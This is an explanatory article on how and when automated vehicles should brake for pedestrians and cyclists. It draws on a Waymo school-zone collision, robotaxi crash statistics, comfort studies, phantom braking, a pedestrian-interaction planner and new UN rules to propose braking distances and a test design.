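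Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries.

The speed limit there was 25 mph (40 km/h), well above the car's speed. But about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site, the car had left a 15 mph (24 km/h) part of the school zone. Its low speed isn't evidence of caution about hidden children, because it had recently turned the corner from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up.

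Whether the car should have been going slower is an open question. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation five days later into whether it "exercised appropriate caution". The agency noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In their accounts, neither agency concludes that the car should have been going slower, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March.

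With the reaction time and braking from the earlier example, a car needs 7.9 m to stop from 17 mph and 6.6 m from 15 mph. Driving at 15 mph would therefore have prevented the collision only if the girl came into view between 6.6 and 7.9 m ahead. If she appeared 5 m ahead, the lower speed would have reduced the impact speed from about 23 km/h to 17 km/h. These figures are only illustrative, because the account doesn't give the distance at which the car detected her or the speed at which it hit her.

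### What robotaxi crash records can and cannot show

Crash rates over many millions of miles can show whether a carefully driven fleet hits fewer people, which one collision can't. The most recent peer-reviewed rates for pedestrians and cyclists come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers did.

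In September 2026, Waymo extended the comparison to the end of June 2026. By then the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The counts below, from Waymo's safety data, include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |

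The counts are small, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. If the expected numbers are right, the 95% range for the true reduction is about 84 to 97% for pedestrians and 74 to 94% for cyclists. By Waymo's definitions, the Santa Monica collision should be one of the seven pedestrian crashes.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less overall. Over about 50 million driverless miles, their rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

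These are strong results for measured safety, but they don't show how much early slowing contributed, because Waymo cars differ from the average human driver in many other ways. They are never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and their sensors cover every direction. They may also react faster and keep more strictly to speed limits. Any of these differences could prevent a pedestrian crash even if the cars braked late whenever they yielded.

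Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for where the cars drive and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but not for the time of day, because the necessary mileage data don't exist. Isolating the effect of early braking would require comparing Waymo's cars with otherwise identical cars that brake late, and the published figures include no such group.

Crash counts also don't show when a car began to slow before the crash or how hard it braked, and they leave out the far more numerous encounters in which a car slowed and nobody was hurt.

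Braking style can distort safety comparisons based on rear-end crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the crash reports that US operators of automated vehicles have to file. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead only about 0.12 times as often as another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the ratio was 1. If automated vehicles brake abruptly, other drivers will hit them from behind more often, which lowers the ratio even though the automated vehicles are not driving more safely.

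Jang looked for this bias by checking how often the vehicles were stationary when a rear-end crash happened. Automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of these crashes and human-driven ones in 65%, so Jang sees no sign of the bias. The check is weak, however, because a vehicle hit while braking hard is still moving. In Waymo's data, rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%, a much smaller reduction than for pedestrians. These counts can't confirm or rule out the bias either, because they don't show how the vehicle in front was braking.

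A company could test early slowing on the road by giving half its fleet software that slows earlier and comparing the two halves. If the new software halved the rate of pedestrian injury crashes, the company would need about 70 such crashes across both halves to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At Waymo's current crash rate, that would take about 3.5 billion miles, 13 times the distance in its latest figures. Comparing near misses instead would give an answer far sooner.

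## Choosing when and how hard an automated vehicle should brake

Developers can't yet use crash records to determine how early a vehicle should start to slow, so they have to rely on experiments and calculations. For example, an automated car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) on a one-lane street could start braking 60, 40 or 25 m before the point where it will stop for someone waiting at the kerb.

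| Braking onset | Deceleration rate | Time from onset to stop | Speed 25 m before the stop | Speed 10 m before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.0 m/s² | 10.8 s | 26 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 40 m | 1.5 m/s² | 7.2 s | 32 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 25 m | 2.5 m/s² | 4.5 s | 40 km/h | 25 km/h |

All three rates are below the about 3 m/s² that counts as severe evasive action, so each stop is safe if nothing goes wrong. But a car that starts braking one second late has 11 m less in which to stop. If it should have started at 60 m, it then needs 1.3 m/s², and if it should have started at 40 m, it needs 2.1 m/s². If it should have started at 25 m, it needs 4.4 m/s², which is well above the threshold for severe braking.

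### When to start slowing

The experiments favour starting earlier than 25 m, but none of them compared these three distances, so they can't single out the best one.

Starting to brake at 60 m has two drawbacks. At 1.0 m/s², the car loses only 7 km/h in the first two seconds, and Trommler and colleagues found that people often didn't notice braking of even 1.5 m/s² at this speed. Pedestrians and cyclists may therefore miss much of the extra warning. The car also has to decide sooner, when it is still more than five seconds from its stopping point at its current speed. A person at the kerb may be waiting for a friend rather than to cross.

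A reasonable default is therefore about 40 m, with 60 m for people who clearly want to cross, such as someone walking straight towards a zebra crossing. These distances are judgements from indirect evidence, and a good experiment could overturn them.

Copying human drivers doesn't settle how far away an automated vehicle should start braking either. In *Modeling vehicle-cyclists' interactions to support automated driving and advanced driving assistance systems* (Mohammadi, Bruneau and Dozza, 2026), people drove through a simulated junction without traffic lights while a virtual cyclist crossed. Drivers yielded more often when they could see the cyclist from farther away and when the car and cyclist would have arrived closer together in time. But neither these factors nor where drivers looked explained where they began to brake. Motion sickness cut the sample from 58 people to 25, so the team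 could have missed a modest effect.

### How hard at first, and how to shape the rest

Braking firmly at first can make up for starting to brake later. Suppose the car starts braking 40 m from its stopping point, slows at 2 m/s² for 2.5 seconds and then eases to 1.0 m/s². It is travelling at 22 km/h when it eases off and 16 km/h when it is 10 m from its stopping point, the same speed at that distance as the car that started braking 20 m earlier. It takes 8.6 seconds to stop, compared with 7.2 seconds for even braking from the same place.

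This braking pattern fits the evidence from Lyon and interACT that strong initial braking helps people understand sooner that the car is yielding, without making them feel much less safe. After the initial firm braking, the car should keep slowing until it stops so that people don't start to doubt that it is yielding.

In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan, Goodridge and colleagues (2026) drove 41 passengers around a test track in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². Passengers generally preferred the two lower rates, but at crosswalks they accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly, so their acceptance of harder braking depends partly on whether they can see a reason for it. By this standard, even starting to brake at 25 m is acceptable to passengers, so their comfort alone is a weak argument for starting at 60 m.

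Other studies found stricter limits. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, by Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), reviews earlier studies in which passengers were comfortable with peak decelerations of 0.5 to 1.3 m/s². But passengers don't always prefer gentler braking. In one of those studies, they thought that a car with a peak of 0.81 m/s² started braking too soon, and they liked it less than one that braked evenly with a peak of 1.35 m/s².

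Passengers also notice jerk, which is how quickly the deceleration changes. Horn and colleagues had 36 passengers experience one even braking profile and two that copied a professional chauffeur, who eased off the accelerator and let the car coast before braking. Passengers rated all three as comfortable. They seemed to prefer even braking at stop signs, but their most common favourite overall was the gentler of the two chauffeur profiles.

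That profile is almost the reverse of what a pedestrian needs. Deceleration reaches only 0.5 m/s² in the first half-second and stays there for two seconds, by which time the car has slowed by just 4 km/h. Braking starts so gently that the passenger barely feels it and a pedestrian at the kerb probably can't see it.

A firm start therefore has to build up gradually. The chauffeur's deceleration at first rose by 0.9 to 1.5 m/s² per second. At that rate, a car takes 1.3 to 2.2 seconds to reach 2 m/s², so the change will be harder to notice from the kerb than in the example. Passengers in the Lyon simulator rated strong-then-soft braking highly when the car stopped 5 m away, which suggests a compromise is possible. But the simulator moved only a little, and the same braking could feel harsher in a real car.

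### Where to stop, and what to do when not yielding

A car should stop nearer 5 m than 2 m from the person's path. This is one of the easiest improvements to make, since the car only has to start braking 3 m sooner. The larger gap also leaves some room if the car brakes slightly late, and it improves the view of the next lane on a wider road.

When the car has priority and is not going to yield, it should normally avoid slowing for a pedestrian or cyclist, because people mistake low speed for yielding. Slowing and then driving on is worse, because it begins just like a real stop. The car still has to slow where a parked van or a queue could hide a pedestrian.

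A car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 14 m for an emergency stop. If someone steps out closer than that, the car will hit them unless they get out of the way. Even when it has right of way, the car should therefore keep its speed only if the person seems likely to stay at the kerb.

### What an early start costs in time

A car that brakes evenly from distance D takes 2D/v seconds to reach its stopping point. One that waits until distance d first covers D − d metres at full speed, then takes 2d/v seconds to stop. The difference is

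2D/v − (D − d)/v − 2d/v = (D − d)/v

In the example, starting to brake at 60 m instead of 25 m makes the car reach the stopping point about 3.2 seconds later (35/11.1). Starting at 40 m makes it about 1.4 seconds later. These figures equal the total added delay only if the pedestrian starts crossing at the same time relative to the car's stop in each case.

If the pedestrian crosses sooner, the car may not have to stop at all. Suppose it brakes at rate a for T seconds, by which time the person has cleared the road, and then speeds up again at rate b. It falls aT²/2 metres behind while braking and a²T²/(2b) metres behind while regaining its speed, so the total delay is

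(aT²/2v) × (1 + a/b)

Suppose the person starts crossing three seconds after the car begins braking at 60 m, and takes another three seconds to cross. By the time they finish, the car is travelling at 18 km/h and is 12 m from its stopping point. If it then accelerates at 1.5 m/s² back to its original speed, it loses only 2.8 seconds by having slowed.

The 25 m car, which brakes later, usually loses more time. In the open-road trial that Tattegrain and colleagues describe, people at a zebra crossing set off on average 1.46 seconds before a car much like this one stopped. If the same happens here, the 25 m car stops, waits another 1.5 seconds and pulls away from a standstill, losing 7.5 seconds in all. The 60 m car loses less time than that if the person sets off within 6.8 seconds after it starts braking. If the person waits until 1.46 seconds before the 60 m car stops, that car loses 10.6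 seconds, 3.2 of them because it braked early.

Whether early braking saves time therefore depends on how much sooner people start moving, and there is only weak evidence that they do start sooner. In Leeds the effect was small, and in Braunschweig people started no sooner when the van braked early. Early braking that people can't recognise delays the car and does little to help the pedestrian.

### Braking for nothing

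Automated vehicles sometimes brake when there is nothing to brake for, and a cyclist or driver close behind may run into them. *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) explains such braking with signal detection theory, which describes decisions made from unreliable evidence. A car brakes when its evidence of a pedestrian passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer people but brake more often for a plastic bag or an empty crossing.

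The team illustrates the trade-off with two imaginary cars whose sensors are equally good. The cautious one fails to brake for 1% of pedestrians and brakes needlessly 75% of the time when nobody is there. The other fails to brake for 75% of pedestrians and brakes needlessly 1% of the time. Only better sensors or software can reduce both errors at once.

Slowing early makes mistakes more likely, because a car that decides from farther away has less evidence, but it also makes each mistake much less harmful. Suppose a cyclist is riding behind the car at 30 km/h, takes 1.6 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². The table shows the gap the cyclist needs to avoid hitting the car if it brakes to a stop.

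| How the car brakes | Gap the cyclist needs |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | 1.9 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 3.8 m |
| 2 m/s² for 2.5 s, then 1.0 m/s² | 6.4 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 11 m |

The firm start loses some of the advantage of gentle braking, so the car should check for vehicles close behind before braking this way. Gentle braking also loses less time when the car slows unnecessarily. If the car detects after two seconds that nobody is crossing, the delay formula gives a loss of about 0.3 seconds at 1.0 m/s², 0.6 at 1.5 and 1.2 at 2.5.

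The 1.6 seconds is the slowest reaction that Berge and colleagues recorded when they put one cyclist behind a simulated automated car. The cyclist stopped every time the car did, whether or not there was a pedestrian, and rode on when the car failed to brake for one. The team suggests that the cyclist may have relied on the car instead of checking the crossing. This hypothesis is useful, but the study offers hardly any evidence for it because the cyclist was a co-author and the virtual pedestrians never moved.

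UC Irvine Institute of Transportation Studies' *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that braking much earlier or later than people do can surprise the drivers behind. This is another reason to prefer 40 m over 60 m in busy traffic. The arithmetic also leaves out the effect of needless slowing. If cars often slow and then drive on, people will learn that slowing doesn't mean stopping, and early braking will lose its value as a signal.

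### People who learn that the car always gives way

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to argue that pedestrians will take advantage of cautious vehicles. It compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians usually give way even where they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If they know the car will stop, they no longer have that reason to wait.

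The logic fits in one line. A person who doesn't mind breaking the rules steps out when

B > pL

where B is the benefit of not waiting, p is the chance that the car fails to stop, and L is the harm if it does. L is enormous, so even a small p keeps people at the kerb. As p approaches zero, a few seconds saved can be enough.

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines city centres where cars can barely move and people switch to walking and cycling. Planners could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could welcome the change and give pedestrians more of the street.

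This is a serious objection to cars that always yield, but not to braking early. A car that always stops late is just as easy to exploit once people know it will stop. Until then, late braking would keep traffic moving only by frightening people, and the car would have less room to stop for anyone who stepped out anyway. A better response is to yield where pedestrians have priority or are likely to step out, and elsewhere to keep going in a way that people can recognise. People could still force the car to stop by stepping into the road, whatever its braking style.

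The prediction also assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves, a point Millard-Ball makes himself, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*. While human drivers share the road, a pedestrian who can't tell the difference still has a reason to wait.

People seem to become bolder with practice. In *Over time and under pressure*, a virtual reality experiment published in April 2026, 30 people crossed in front of automated vehicles in two sessions. In the second session, they set off 31% earlier and looked at the vehicle 59% less. Some of this may be familiarity with the headset and the task, and setting off earlier isn't the same as taking advantage of the car. The drop in looking is more worrying, because people who stop watching the car won't notice when it isn't going to stop.

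### Lost traffic flow

In dense traffic, a delay to one car also delays every car behind it. If cars at one crossing yield 100 times an hour, starting to brake at 60 m instead of 25 m could take up as much as 5.3 minutes of that lane's time every hour. Starting at 40 m could take up 2.3 minutes. This lost time matters on a busy street, though cars that avoid a full stop would recover some of it.

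Early slowing therefore makes most sense where it is likely to get the pedestrian to cross sooner. If a pedestrian is looking at a phone and shows no sign of moving, there is no benefit in the car creeping towards them for ten seconds. It could start slowing at 40 m instead, and gradually speed up again if the person clearly isn't going to cross.

### Planning around the pedestrian's response

Engineers can also have the car predict how the person will react and choose its braking accordingly. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) describes such a planner from the Honda Research Institute Europe and the University of Alcalá.

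The planner generates a large set of possible manoeuvres. Each one takes the car to a certain point on the road by a certain time, as smoothly as possible, and then on past the pedestrian. The planner discards any that the car couldn't perform. For the rest, it estimates how likely the pedestrian is to cross at each moment. The estimate uses the two quantities from the Leeds study, tau (the time to collision) and tau-dot (the rate at which tau changes).

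p(gap) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2(tau − 5)))

p(braking) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.7(tau-dot − 0.5)))

p(cross) = 0.37 × p(braking) + 0.63 × p(gap)

The first value reaches one half when the car is five seconds away, and the second when tau-dot is 0.5. The simulated person makes a fresh decision every second, so the chance that they have crossed after n seconds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the values of p(cross) at each decision. A yielding car that brakes for longer gives the person more chances to respond. Finally, the planner scores each manoeuvre on passenger comfort, the car's progress, and the pedestrian's expected progress and waiting time, and picks the best total.

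In this model, ordinary braking does little to persuade people to cross. When a car is 30 m away at a constant 36 km/h, it is three seconds from the person, and the formulas give an 8% chance that the person crosses at that moment. If the car is braking at 1.7 m/s², just enough to stop at the person, the chance rises to only 11%. To persuade people sooner, the car has to brake harder than necessary, so that its time to collision starts to grow. This supports braking firmly at the start, though for a different reason than the Lyon results do.

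Amann and colleagues simulated a car approaching a person at 36 km/h from three distances. From 30 m, the planner kept the car's speed constant because the drawbacks of yielding outweighed the small chance that the person would cross. From 40 m, it slowed the car sharply enough to open a gap for the person to cross. From 90 m, it predicted that the person would cross immediately and let the car speed up slightly.

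Developers should be careful with the first two choices. From 30 m, the car could have stopped quite gently, so at a zebra crossing the pedestrian's priority would have to override the planner. From 40 m, the manoeuvre slows the car without committing it to a stop. A pedestrian who hesitates and then steps out just as the car speeds up has made the same mistake as people in Tzigieras's experiment, who thought a car slowing to half its speed was yielding. The planner updates its decision as the person moves, which should help, but its score has no term for the safety margin.

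No pedestrians took part, and the formulas are approximations from earlier studies, including the one in Leeds. The simulated person's decisions also don't depend on earlier ones, whereas real people who refuse a gap often wait for the car to stop.

More realistic simulated pedestrians would make such planners easier to test before they are used on real streets. In a doctoral thesis at Leeds, Wang (2026) compared a human-like pedestrian model with the rule-based pedestrian in the CARLA driving simulator. The human-like model accepted gaps in traffic more realistically, and the car braked more smoothly for it. Difficult scenarios generated with the model also helped tune the car's braking.

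### Should cars slow earlier in rain and on hills?

*Pedestrian Profiling Based on Road Crossing Decisions* (2025) recommends that automated vehicles drive more cautiously downhill in rain and start slowing as far from pedestrians as possible. A team led by Sachita Shahi at Coventry University asked 281 people in the UK and Australia to imagine crossing a road in 16 situations. In each, an automated car or lorry approached uphill or downhill, in sun or rain, from 40 or 80 m away. They marked on a scale from 1 to 20 whether they would cross.

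Participants were most willing to cross in front of a small car coming uphill on a sunny day from 80 m away (13.5), and least willing in front of a lorry coming downhill in the rain from 40 m away (6.0). All four factors had a significant effect.

But the vehicle always travelled at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h), so the advice to slow earlier is an inference the study did not test. At that speed, 80 m gives a person about six seconds to cross and 40 m gives three. People's preference for 80 m shows that they want more time, but it doesn't show that they want to see a car braking. Coventry University (2025) went slightly further when it announced the results, suggesting that vehicles "signal safely earlier through deceleration".

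The advice for rain is still sound because a wet road reduces how hard a car can brake. If it halved a car's maximum braking to 4.5 m/s², the car that started braking one second late in the 25 m example would need almost all of that to stop, while the car that started one second late in the 40 m example would need less than half.

The team also classified 52 pedestrians as risk-averse, 27 as resolute and 202 as indecisive, and the university suggests that developers could tailor vehicles to each type. This would be hard to do safely because a car can't use a personality questionnaire to identify a pedestrian's type, and mistaking a hesitant person for a bold one could lead it to brake too late. Braking that works for the most cautious group is safer for everyone.

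### What the rules require

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared way of checking that vehicles meet them (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to show through simulation, track tests and road trials that their systems can drive safely and obey traffic rules (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). The rules, which take effect in January 2027, also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and record data (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

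The regulation is still a draft. According to a treaty notice (United Nations, 2026), the UN received it on 28 July and will treat it as adopted after six months unless countries object.

These accounts describe general safety duties but mention no minimum distance for starting to brake, deceleration rate for yielding or duty to make slowing easy for pedestrians to read. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a draft guidance document from May 2026, which explains and illustrates the requirements without adding obligations. The UN documents also don't settle what EU or UK law requires, so a developer can't cite them as proof that early, legible braking is compulsory or optional there.

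### What a fair test should record

One experiment at 40 km/h could settle much of this. It would compare even braking from 60, 40 and 25 m with braking that starts firmly at 40 m. The two conditions with braking from 40 m would show the effect of firmness, because both begin braking at the same distance.

In perhaps a third to a half of the trials, the car should not yield. Some of those cars should hold their speed, and others should slow and then drive on. Without them, a participant who believes that every car will stop gets a perfect score. The team can score how well people tell the cars apart with d′, a measure from signal detection theory:

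d′ = Z(share who recognise yielding) − Z(share who wrongly expect yielding)

Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If 90% of people recognise one style of yielding, but 65% also expect the non-yielding car to stop, d′ is 0.9. If 80% recognise another style and 20% expect the non-yielding car to stop, d′ is 1.7. The second style is much more informative, even though fewer people recognise the real stop.

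Participants should rate perceived safety and trust separately after each trial. They could also rate the car's approach as it happens, as participants did by swiping on a tablet in a study by Tian and colleagues at Hunan University. They should preferably do this in trials where they don't have to cross, because the task could distract them. In the crossing trials, the team should time how long each person takes to set off, starting the clock when the car passes the same point on the road in every trial. If the clock started when the car began braking, people would seem to set off sooner than they really did when the car braked late.

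For each crossing, the team should also calculate how many seconds the person would have had to spare if the car had stopped braking when they stepped out. The team should group people who wait for a complete stop separately, because their much larger margins will hide everyone else's. It should measure delay to the pedestrian, the car and any traffic behind it until the car returns to its original speed.

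The same participants should return for at least one more session, since the advantage of early braking may shrink as they get used to the cars. Cyclists need their own version of the study, in which the car sometimes turns across their path.
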